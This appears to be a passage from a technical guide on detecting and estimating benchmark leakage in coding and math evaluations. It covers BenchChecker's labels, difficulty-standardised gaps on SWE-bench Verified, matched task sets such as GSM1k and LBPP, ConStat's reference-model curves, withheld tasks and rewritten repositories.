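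The patch test checks whether the project already contained the fix, without running the model being evaluated. It strips comments and formatting from the gold patch and finds the matching function in the last version of the project before the cutoff. A separate model, which represents code as lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lines are. The fix counts as present if every block of the patch has a close counterpart. In doubtful cases, BenchChecker inserts the code from that version into the buggy program, and the fix counts as present if all the benchmark's tests pass. BenchChecker labels a task leaked if it passes both the repository test and the patch test, and clean otherwise.

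### How well the labels hold up

Wu and colleagues validated BenchChecker on three open models, StarCoder-15B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeGen2-16B, and six repair benchmarks. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked task gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. BenchChecker scored around 0.9, including 0.945 for StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified. Four older methods, which rely on the probabilities a model assigns to a text, scored close to 0.5. These methods can hardly detect a fix as small as one in the astronomy library Astropy, which replaces the value `1` with `right`.

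The validation wrongly treats all three models as having trained on the Stack v2, when only StarCoder2 did. StarCoder came out in May 2023, before the Stack v2 existed. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, built that collection from an archive dated September 2023. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a newer model that reuses StarCoder's data, traces that data to version 1.2 of the Stack. CodeGen2 cannot have used version 2 either, since *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) describes the model months before that version's release.

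This makes no difference to the patch test's published scores. The test never queries a model, so all three models get identical results on each benchmark. These results measure how well a project's history predicts the contents of one public dataset, not whether a model learned the fix. The repository test's near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified come mainly from telling the benchmark's 12 well-known projects apart from 100 projects created after September 2023. That is easier than telling whether a developer left one particular well-known project out of the training data.

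### Results on two repair benchmarks

Wu and colleagues then examined 159 leaderboard submissions, 123 for SWE-bench Verified and 36 for the 128 Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several languages. According to the repository test, every project was in the training data of every commercial model, so only the patch test and the model's cutoff determined which tasks counted as clean. Models with similar cutoffs get clean sets of the same size. Claude 4, Qwen3-Coder and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed each have 174 clean tasks, while GPT-5 has 149.

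They report results as relative drops from the score on all tasks to the score on clean tasks. For the ten best submissions on SWE-bench Verified, the drop ranged from 5.2 to 11.8 per cent. On tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, the drop was between 20 and 29 per cent. On Multi-SWE-bench, the top ten dropped by between 9.9 and 55.9 per cent. Llama 4 had the largest relative drop, although its score fell by less than 9 percentage points, from 15.6 to 6.9 per cent.

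Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. But the clean set also contains more of the hard bugs, so supporting that conclusion requires separating the effect of difficulty from the effect of exposure during training.

### Standardising by difficulty

The top submission on SWE-bench Verified, Doubao-Seed with the agent TRAE, solved 394 of the 500 tasks. It solved 130 of the 174 clean tasks (74.7 per cent) and, by subtraction, 264 of the 326 leaked ones (81.0 per cent), a raw gap of 6.3 percentage points.

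The two sets have different mixes of difficulty. Tasks of one to four hours make up 14 per cent of the clean set but only 5 per cent of the leaked set, which would produce a gap even if memory played no part. The remedy is to compare leaked and clean tasks within each *difficulty stratum*, a group of tasks of similar difficulty, and then average the differences. Weighting each stratum by its share of the full benchmark gives both sets the same mix:

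| Estimated time to fix | Leaked | Clean | Difference (points) | Weight | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 121/137 = 88.3% | 48/57 = 84.2% | +4.1 | 194/500 = 0.388 | +1.6 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 132/170 = 77.6% | 73/91 = 80.2% | −2.6 | 261/500 = 0.522 | −1.3 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 10/17 = 58.8% | 9/25 = 36.0% | +22.8 | 42/500 = 0.084 | +1.9 |
| Over 4 hours | 1/2 = 50.0% | 0/1 = 0.0% | +50.0 | 3/500 = 0.006 | +0.3 |
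| Standardised gap | | | | | +2.5 |

More than half of the raw gap disappears. In the largest stratum, which holds 261 of the 500 tasks, the model did slightly better on clean tasks than on leaked ones.

The standard error shows how much of the remaining 2.5 points could be chance. With w for a stratum's weight, p for a pass rate and n for a number of tasks:

SE² = Σ w² × [p_leaked(1 − p_leaked) / n_leaked + p_clean(1 − p_clean) / n_clean]

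The four strata contribute 4.6, 7.5, 1.7 and less than 0.1 squared percentage points to the variance. The total is 13.9, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −5 to +10 points, so 500 tasks are too few to distinguish a moderate leak effect from none.

Even this margin may be too narrow, because the formula treats tasks as independent although they come from only 12 projects. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) studied how best to choose the code a model sees before it attempts a SWE-bench Verified task. Resampling whole projects rather than single tasks gave a 95 per cent interval about 12 points wide for GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, compared with roughly 8 points assuming independent tasks. For a smaller model, resampling by project narrowed the interval.

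The leak affects only the leaked tasks' scores, so to estimate inflation, we multiply each difference in the table by the number of leaked tasks in its stratum and divide by 500. The results add up to 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.4. Without the strata, the estimate would have been 4.1 points.

The large drop on one-to-four-hour tasks is based on only 42 tasks, 17 leaked and 25 clean. The difference of 22.8 points has a standard error of about 15. If Doubao-Seed had solved three more of the clean tasks, its relative drop would have been 8 per cent instead of 20. The other nine leading submissions show similar drops, but they attempted the same 42 tasks, and seven of them use Claude 4 models. If the 25 clean tasks happen to be harder than the 17 leaked ones, all ten submissions would show a drop for that reason. In the top stratum, Doubao-Seed's relative drop is 100 per cent because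 it solved one of the three tasks and failed the only clean one.

Standardising does not always remove the gap. On Multi-SWE-bench, the leading submission, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a raw gap of 15.0 points. Weighting by the benchmark's easy, medium and hard categories reduces the gap to 14.3 points, with a standard error of 6.9.

### Why the relative drop shrinks in newer models

On SWE-bench Verified, the relative drop fell from 42.5 per cent for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2 per cent for Doubao-Seed in 2025. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that newer models generalize better. The trend looks different when the gap is expressed in points. The table uses their counts for the best submission with each model, and the last column is standardised in the same way as above.

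| Model, release | All tasks | Clean tasks | Relative drop | Raw gap | Standardised gap (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 12.9 points | 9.9 (3.8) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 18.7 points | 15.0 (4.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 21.9 points | 18.5 (4.5) |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 10.3 points | 5.0 (3.8) |
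| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 6.3 points | 2.5 (3.7) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 10.5 points | 6.1 (4.3) |

The relative drop for Doubao-Seed was an eighth of GPT-4's, but the raw gap was only halved. Most of the decrease in the relative drop comes from higher scores, because the measure divides the gap by the overall score, and the same loss in points therefore looks smaller for a stronger model. Strong models also have less room for a gap, because they solve most tasks in both sets.

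Odds allow a fairer comparison between weak and strong models. GPT-4's odds of solving a leaked task were 2.35 times its odds of solving a clean one. A model with the same ratio but Doubao-Seed's overall score would solve about 84 per cent of the leaked tasks and 69 per cent of the clean ones, a relative drop of about 12 per cent. A higher pass rate alone would therefore reduce the drop from GPT-4's 42.5 per cent to about 12 per cent. Doubao-Seed's actual drop was smaller still, at 5.2 per cent, but it was the smallest among the six models from 2025, whose drops ranged up to 14.7 per cent.

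The older models' gaps are harder to dismiss because they remain large after standardising, at 15 points for GPT-4o and 18.5 for DeepSeek-V3, three to four times their standard errors. Either memorisation helped these models considerably, or the clean tasks are harder in ways the time estimates do not capture.

There is some evidence for such hidden differences. Wu and colleagues looked at clean tasks that the ten leading submissions either all solved or all failed. The issue text hinted at the solution in 21 of the 61 tasks that all ten solved, and in none of the 25 that all ten failed. Most of the solved tasks needed changes in only one file, while 15 of the failed ones needed changes in several. If clean tasks more often lack hints or involve several files than leaked tasks with the same time estimate, standardising by time will leave a score gap that isn't caused by memorisation.

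### What makes a patch clean

BenchChecker labels a fix clean if the project's programmers rewrote or removed it before the cutoff, or added it afterwards. Since most SWE-bench Verified fixes date from before 2023, the clean ones are mainly those that were rewritten or removed. They may come from busier parts of a project, or they may have been incomplete. Large fixes are also more likely to be labeled clean, because a fix counts as leaked only if every block of it is still in the code at the cutoff. For Doubao-Seed, 25 of the 42 one-to-four-hour tasks are clean, compared with 57 of the 194 tasks under 15 minutes.

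A later cutoff also tends to produce a larger clean set, because programmers keep rewriting old code. The set has 132 tasks for GPT-4 and 174 for Claude 4. This is strange, because the developers of a newer model have had more opportunities to collect the fixes. If they reuse an older dataset such as the Stack v2, they still train on fixes that have since disappeared from the projects.

This oddity could help test the method. At least 25 tasks are clean for Claude 4 but leaked for GPT-5, whose cutoff is earlier. If a fix's presence in the latest code helps a model, GPT-5 should do better relative to Claude 4 on those tasks than on tasks that carry the same label for both. Comparing the two models on the same tasks would control for difficulty.

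Fixes can survive elsewhere after they disappear from the main project. About 3 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified fixes and around 10 per cent of those in the Java benchmarks were in the Stack v2, even though the project's last version before the cutoff no longer contained them. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outdated copies of projects. Other fixes still exist but have moved. One fix in the Java library Jackson added a safety check that its programmers later moved to a new class. The original file kept only a call to the check, so the comparison found the call but not the check itself.

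The training data may also contain the discussion around a fix. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues took only the latest version of each project's main code, but they also trained the model on GitHub issues, Stack Overflow answers and pull requests with their code changes. They kept only about 100 pull requests from any project with more than 1,000, so a given fix from a large project probably did not enter the data through its pull request. They set no such limit for issues, which supply the task descriptions in SWE-bench. Semantic duplicates can also make a clean task familiar to a model, and Spiesberger and colleagues found such duplicates in the training data of the open model Olmo 3.

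Wrong labels shrink the measured gap, as they do in comparisons by date. Let a be the share of the leaked set that the model never saw and b the share of the clean set that it did see. If the mislabelled tasks are otherwise typical, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

On SWE-bench Verified, the patch test recognized 97.9 per cent of the fixes that were in the Stack v2 and wrongly reported 10.3 per cent of the absent ones as present. Since 78.9 per cent of all fixes were present, about 3 per cent of the tasks labelled leaked are actually clean (a ≈ 0.03) and about 8 per cent of those labelled clean are actually leaked (b ≈ 0.08). These errors make the measured gap 11 per cent too small. But the error rates cover only source files, and a model may have seen solutions elsewhere. If it had seen solutions to half of the tasks labelled clean, a true gap of 10 points would be measured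 as less than 5. Doubao-Seed's gap of 2.5 points could be too low because of wrong labels, or too high because the clean tasks are harder.

Sorting whole projects by likely exposure avoids labelling individual fixes, but it is cruder. Adkins and Trapaidze found that models solve more tasks when the prompt contains longer extracts from fewer files, and they used projects' GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, to check whether memorization explained this. If longer extracts worked by helping models recall training data, the benefit should have been greater for popular projects, but it hardly varied with popularity (the rank correlation was about 0.12). As they acknowledge, all 12 projects are popular, so the comparison includes no projects that the models are unlikely to have seen.

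Even projects created after a model's training cutoff may contain code that was in its training data. Wu and colleagues ran the repository test on 580 projects from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, all from the last three months of 2023. The test flagged 12 to 14 per cent of the projects as seen for each of three models with reported cutoffs around or before that time. Chance alone should produce about 5 per cent. One flagged project bundled several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

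For models whose developers train on complete project histories, Wu and colleagues recommend excluding every task from a project that passes the repository test. All 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified pass this test for every commercial model they examined, so the rule would leave no clean tasks.

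## Building a new task set to match a leaked one

If every task in a benchmark may have leaked, researchers can write or collect similar new tasks to serve as the clean set and use the whole benchmark as the leaked set. All of the benchmark's tasks then count as leaked, so f in the earlier formula is 1, and the gap equals the inflation if the new tasks are exactly as hard as the old ones. Most of the work goes into meeting that condition and showing that it holds, as two studies outside coding illustrate, one on school arithmetic and one on common misconceptions.

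### A twin for a mathematics benchmark

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to mirror it. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that also took that many. The mix of short and long problems followed GSM8K's.

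Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. This step and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The remaining answers were still slightly larger than GSM8K's, and language models have more trouble with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the two sets more comparable.

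The team checked the match in three ways. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, and succeeded in 21.8 per cent of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets.

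The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Models from the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. With sets of this size, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3 points for a model that solves three quarters of the problems, which could explain a 2-point drop but is unlikely to explain an 8-point one. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved over half of GSM1k.

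Leaked problems probably explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had a large gap but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on material similar to the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. The drop in score on a newly built set includes all of these effects, because none of them raises the score on problems that did not exist when the model was developed.

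### Four attempts to tell the sets apart

A holdout set is the part of a dataset that developers keep out of training so they can test a model on it later. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tried to create one after the fact, which they call a retro-holdout, for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They accept a new set only if none of four statistical tests can distinguish it from the original at the 5 per cent level.

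| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Three models treated as older than TruthfulQA answer both sets | Differences of 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points, with margins of 2.8, 7.4 and 8.0 |
| Classifier | BERT, a small language model, learns to sort questions into old and new | 53.7% correct (chance: 50%) |
| People | 23 participants look for the new question among three, 230 times in all | 31.3% correct (chance: 33.3%) |
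| Wording | Software compares how similar the questions are within each set and within random mixtures of both | p-values of 6.7% and 93.5% |

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models on the old and new questions, and some scored up to 16 points lower on the new ones. GPT-4 lost 11.1 points and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. Commercial models also showed clear gaps, unlike on GSM1k. Memorization may help more with factual questions than with arithmetic, which a strong model can work out without it.

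Haimes and colleagues rebuilt only unfiltered questions from TruthfulQA's category on misconceptions. The benchmark's creators had filtered many of the other questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering. The same problem affects any benchmark whose creators used a model to remove easy tasks.

They also ran their tests on the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. The classifier could tell them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance, and the wording test gave a p-value of 3.0 per cent. GSM1k would therefore have failed the stricter standard, even though human annotators could hardly tell the two sets apart. These results show that the new problems are worded differently, but not that they are harder.

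### Why passing the tests does not prove a match

A test may find no difference between two sets because it is too weak to detect one, and Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that no test can establish that two sets have the same origin. Their difficulty check had margins of 7 or 8 points for two of the three older models, so it could have missed a difference in difficulty of several points, which would account for a good part of an 11-point gap. They also revised their questions repeatedly, using tools that show how the new ones differ from the old. This makes the sets more alike, but passing the tests after many revisions is weaker evidence than passing them at the first attempt.

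Old models' scores are also a poor test of whether two task sets are equally hard if the models can solve only the easiest tasks. Suppose half of each set is easy, and the other half is moderately hard in one set and extremely hard in the other. A weak model solves the easy half of both and gets the same score, while a strong model would do much worse on the second set. Haimes and colleagues tried to improve their older models' performance by giving them example questions and allowing several answers, but this only partly solves the problem. For the same reason, the agreement between GPT-2's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard.

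A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would be tolerable, say 3 points, and to accept the match only if the confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and it requires many tasks. If a reference model solves half of each set, the 90 per cent interval normally used for this test extends 1.645 × √(0.5/n) either side of the observed difference, where n is the number of tasks per set. With 100 tasks, that is almost 12 points. Even if the observed difference is exactly zero, each set needs about 1,500 tasks to get this below 3 points, and few coding benchmarks are that large.

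### New and matched sets for code

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) introduced LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set of 161 new problems in the format of HumanEval. Annotators with programming contest experience wrote the problems from scratch or took inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online. Reviewers checked that the problems could not easily be found with a web search, and rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

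All 28 models in the study scored 15 to 43 points lower on LBPP than on HumanEval. GPT-4o fell from 90 to 63 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 88 to 64. These gaps are weak evidence about leaks, because LBPP is deliberately harder as well as new. Its annotators had to write problems that a strong model could not solve.

In a more informative experiment, Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct, a popular collection of machine-generated coding exercises, to the training data of Cohere's Command R model. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9 per cent and its MBPP score by 2 per cent, while its LBPP score stayed the same. The collection contains exercises equivalent to HumanEval problems, so a leak could explain the result. But practice on easy exercises could also raise scores on an easy test like HumanEval without raising them on a hard one like LBPP. Testing the model on a new task set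 as easy as HumanEval would have distinguished between these explanations.

For repair tasks, researchers can use existing benchmarks instead of writing new tasks. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) compared SWE-bench Verified with other bug-fixing sets in *Does SWE-bench-verified test agent ability or model memory?*. A guide to evaluating coding agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), rates this comparison as "directional" evidence, but GSM1k and the retro-holdout study as "strong". The lower rating makes sense because the other sets were not built to match Verified. Their tasks may come from different projects and have been filtered differently, so a gap in scores could have causes other than leakage.

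Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, matched SWE-bench Verified more closely. They searched 5,172 bug fixes outside SWE-bench for a match to each of 200 Verified tasks, and found one for 199 of them. Both fixes in a pair had to come from the same project and be adopted within a year of each other. The number of changed files could differ by at most one, and the length of the issue by at most 200 words. On ten measured features, the averages of the two groups differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

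The models received only the project's name and the text of the issue, and had to name up to three files that the fix changed. Yang and colleagues dropped pairs in which either issue gave away the answer, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71 per cent of the Verified tasks and 61 per cent of their partners. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64 and 57 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals for the gaps run from −3 to +23 points and from −7 to +21, so both results are compatible with no difference. The study would have needed roughly 350 pairs to detect a true 10-point gap four times out of five.

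These gaps also do not measure inflation directly, because naming a file from memory is only one step towards a repair and the study did not compare pass rates. The partner tasks are public too, so the models may have trained on their fixes. At most, the comparison can detect the extra exposure a fix gets from being in a famous benchmark. Part of the gap could also come from OpenAI's screening of the Verified tasks, which favoured clearly written issues, because matching on length does not remove that difference.

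### Using other models to predict the score

If two sets cannot be made equally hard, researchers can instead estimate how scores on one normally relate to scores on the other. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use a group of reference models for this. They test each reference model on the public benchmark and on a second, similar benchmark, and fit a curve that converts a score on the second into an expected score on the first. The estimate for a suspect model is its excess over the curve:

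excess = actual public score − public score expected from the second benchmark

In their illustration, a model scores 60 per cent on the second benchmark. The curve converts this to 37 per cent on the public benchmark, but the model actually scores 72 per cent there, an excess of 35 points. Subtracting one score from the other would give only 12 points, which understates the excess because the public benchmark is much harder.

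To build the curve, ConStat pairs the reference models' scores on the two benchmarks by rank, lowest with lowest, second lowest with second lowest, and so on, then connects the pairs with a smooth line. It resamples both the tasks and the reference models to estimate how much of an excess could be due to chance.

The scores that Matton and colleagues published are enough for a simplified version, with straight lines in place of the smooth curve. In this example, Qwen1.5-72B is the suspect and the other 27 models are the references. Qwen1.5-72B solved 20 per cent of LBPP. The seventh- and eighth-lowest reference scores are 19 and 22 per cent on LBPP, and 53 and 60 per cent on HumanEval. Since 20 is a third of the way from 19 to 22, the expected HumanEval score is a third of the way from 53 to 60, or about 55 per cent. The model actually scored 63 per cent, an excess of 8 points. The table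 shows the same calculation for three other models.

| Model | LBPP | HumanEval, expected | HumanEval, actual | Difference between the two tests | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 20% | 55% | 63% | 43 points | +8 points |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 82% | 92% | 42 points | +10 points |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 39% | 75% | 73% | 34 points | −2 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 92% | 90% | 27 points | −2 points |

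DeepSeek Coder's 34-point difference, though large, is what the other models' scores predict. They also predict 35 of Qwen1.5-72B's 43 points. The remaining 8 points could be due to chance, since the limited number of tasks alone gives them a standard error of about 5. Mistral Large has a slightly larger excess, but Claude 2 scores about 8 points below what the same calculation predicts, so deviations of this size are not unusual.

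Even a reliable excess may not come from leaked tasks. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a score that does not carry over to similar tests, so their estimate also includes the effects of narrow practice and of selecting model versions by benchmark score. The estimate is also relative to 27 reference models, which have probably seen the benchmark too, since Matton and colleagues found every HumanEval problem at least 43 times in public GitHub repositories. If a leak had raised every model's score by 10 points, the method would show no excess for any of them.

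The choice of second benchmark still matters. Dekoninck and colleagues tested Phi-2 on GSM8K, with MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, as the second benchmark, and found an excess of 39 points. They do not attribute this to a leak. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA required it to name an option immediately, which probably put a small model trained for reasoning at a disadvantage. A curve based on other models corrects for the average difference between two tests, but not for a difference that affects one model more than the rest.

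The method works well when the sets are better matched. Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure how much this inflated their scores. ConStat's estimates, based on newly generated questions, correlated closely with the measured inflation (r² = 0.94). These trials covered mathematics, science and general knowledge questions but no coding tasks.

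### SWE-Bench Pro as a poor match

SWE-Bench Pro consists of repair and feature tasks from public and private projects, with 731 tasks in its public part. In 2025, the leading submission to SWE-bench Verified solved 78.8 per cent of the tasks, while the pass rate of frontier models on Pro's public tasks started at 23.3 per cent. This gap of about 55 points would measure the inflation from leaks only if Pro were a clean set that matched Verified, but Pro's tasks are longer.

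But frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks rose to 80.3 per cent within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026). If the first score showed the models' real ability and the Verified score came mostly from memory, then either their ability grew enormously in those eight months or the Pro tasks leaked as well.

A difference in difficulty is a simpler explanation for the early gap. Pro's creators wanted its tasks to be longer than Verified's, and earlier comparisons of Verified with fresh tasks found differences of at most about 24 points, partly because of difficulty. Better models can then explain the rise on Pro from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, which multiplies the odds of success by about 13. If the odds on Verified had grown by the same factor, its top score would have risen from 78.8 to 98 per cent. Newer models solve at least 90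 per cent of Verified in every difficulty band, so the scores on both benchmarks are roughly consistent with Pro having harder tasks and models having improved.

New leaks may also have contributed. Pro's public tasks come from the history of real projects, and their fixes were available to anyone collecting training data. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are faulty, so models must have passed faulty tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some faulty tests are too lenient, but others require details missing from the task, and remembering the original fix would help a model pass those.

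Difficulty probably accounts for most of the original 55 points, but the public scores don't show how much of the later rise comes from better models and how much from leaks. Pro also has withheld tasks, and comparing scores on the two sets could help show this. If both scores rose together, better models would be the likely cause, whereas a much faster rise in the public score would point to a leak.

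### Which features to match

The SWE-Bench Pro example raises the question of what makes one repair task harder than another. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed 45,769 tasks that the model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted, usually several times each. They trained a statistical model to use 54 features of each task's gold patch, project and text to predict whether at least one attempt would succeed.

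The predictions had an AUC of 0.863, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using only features of the patch gave 0.846, and using only features of the project gave 0.839. The three most important features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate places the patch edits, and the distance between those places. Models failed more often when these were high. Using only the task's text gave 0.599, but the text mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one text feature was among the five strongest influences for 70 per cent of those tasks, compared with 7 per cent of the hardest tasks.

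These results suggest what to compare when building a matched set:

| Feature | What to compare | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The fix | Lines deleted and added, separate edits, distance between edits, files changed | Strongest predictors of success |
| The project | The same project if possible, otherwise the number of files and the layout of folders | Almost as predictive as the fix |
| The description | Length, ambiguous wording, hints at the solution | Matters most for medium tasks |
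| Selection | Human screening, removal of tasks that a model could solve | Made LBPP harder than HumanEval |
| Age | Date of the fix, library versions | Models may not know recent versions |
| The tests | Number of tests, and whether they demand details that the task omits | A correct program may fail |

Matching these features is necessary but not sufficient, because all 54 together explained only 41 per cent of the variation in pass rates. Some of the rest is luck, since the same model often solves a task on one attempt and fails on another, but some must be difficulty that the features miss. Al-Haque and Johnson also studied a single model and agent, mostly on Python projects. They divided the tasks at random for training and testing, so tasks from one project could end up in both groups, and the project's size and layout may have served partly to identify it. That is a good reason to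 choose new tasks from the same projects, as Yang and colleagues did, rather than just from projects of similar size.

A more direct approach is to match tasks by how often models solve them. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on using a model's internal activity to detect leaks, proposes a panel of reference models that either predate the benchmark or have training data known to be clean. The share of the panel that solves a task measures its difficulty, and researchers resample the two sets until they have the same mix of difficulties. This captures sources of difficulty that a list of task features would miss. But if the panel models were trained on the leaked tasks, those tasks appear easier than they are. Researchers then match them with new tasks that really are easy, and the measured score gap is too small.

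### Withholding tasks from the start

Benchmark creators can avoid building a matching set years later by publishing some of the tasks and keeping the rest private. Both parts then come from the same writers and the same selection process. If the creators divide the tasks at random, any initial difference in difficulty is due to chance.

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed this plan in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. They collected 100 tasks from engineers who wrote new change requests for codebases they knew, along with their own unpublished solutions. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects, and the median solution changes 471 lines. The team released 24 tasks and withheld 76. They compared all 100 with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. With partial credit allowed, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7 per cent.

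Vrdoljak and colleagues report one score per model for all 100 tasks, without separate scores for the 24 public and 76 private tasks. Even with separate scores, a single comparison of the two parts would be imprecise. The margin of error for the gap would be about 11 points either way, judging by how much Claude's results vary between tasks.

Repeating the comparison over time is more powerful, because the tasks stay the same and their difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose a model trained before the release scores 70 per cent on the public tasks and 66 on the private ones. A year later, a new model scores 88 and 76. The initial 4-point gap cannot come from a leak, so it must reflect easier public tasks or chance. The gap is now 12 points, so the estimated effect of the release is 8 points. This is a difference in differences, with the private tasks as the control. It works only while models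 have room to improve on both sets of tasks, because once they solve nearly all of the public ones, the gap can only shrink.

Withheld tasks can also leak. Researchers have to send tasks over the internet to test a commercial model, and Matton and colleagues warn that developers may later use such traffic as training data. For this reason, the GSM1k team kept some finished problems out of even its private test set. Testing a model on ExpertCrowd-SWE may expose the task descriptions to the model's developer, but not the engineers' solutions or the hidden graders.

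Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that the code surrounding both the public and private tasks comes from public projects and is probably in the training data. Comparing scores on the two sets therefore measures only how much publishing the tasks raises scores, not how much worse a model would do on a company's private code. SWE-Bench Pro's commercial tasks are closer to that situation, but again, a model could score lower on them because they are harder.

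## Rewriting leaked tasks so that memory no longer helps

Researchers can rewrite leaked tasks instead of looking for new ones that are equally hard. They change a task's wording, names or layout, keep the logic of its solution, and test the model on both versions. The model should do about equally well on both if it works out the solution, but worse on the rewritten version if it remembers the solution. Each task serves as its own control because both sets contain the same problems from the same sources.

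An early benchmark, EvoEval, shows why rewritten problems should be compared with their own originals. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) used GPT-4 to turn HumanEval problems into new ones and tested 51 models on them. For one set, GPT-4 made a small change to each of 100 problems, such as asking for a count of lowercase vowels instead of all vowels. The models' average score on this set was 5.0 per cent lower than on all of HumanEval, but 24.0 per cent lower than on the 100 originals, which were easier than the rest.

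Across all five sets with changed content, scores fell by 39.4 per cent on average. Most of that fall can't measure a leak, because GPT-4 had also added requirements or merged two problems into one, which made the tasks harder. Two further sets only reworded the descriptions. On those, models trained to follow instructions scored 3 to 4 per cent lower, and base models scored slightly higher. A rewrite can therefore change a score in two ways:

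drop in score = help from memory that the rewrite removes + difficulty that the rewrite adds

The second term is negative if the rewrite makes a task easier. Researchers want the first term, but they observe only the sum.

### Disguising a repository

For repair tasks, Chen and colleagues built a system called SchrodingerRepo, which changes a SWE-bench task at four levels:

- Level 1 rewords the issue. One language model paraphrases and reorders the text, and a second checks that no requirement is missing.
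- Level 2 renames the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, can become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names too. A translator sits between the agent and the real code, so the agent sees and types only the new names while the original program runs underneath. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
- Level 3 shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, except where one definition needs another to come first.
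- Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, bug included.

To save computation, Chen and colleagues applied Levels 3 and 4 only to the files or passages that the gold patch changes. They checked these two levels by running the benchmark's tests. Tests that passed before the rewrite had to pass after it, and the tests that expose the bug had to keep failing. An engineer reviewed the reworded issues, and reviewers inspected 100 random tasks for each level. These checks are good evidence that the task is still the same, but not that it is equally hard.

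The models attempted three different rewrites of each task using mini-swe-agent, a simple agent program. The table gives average pass rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Code rewritten | All four | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
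| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | | | | | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

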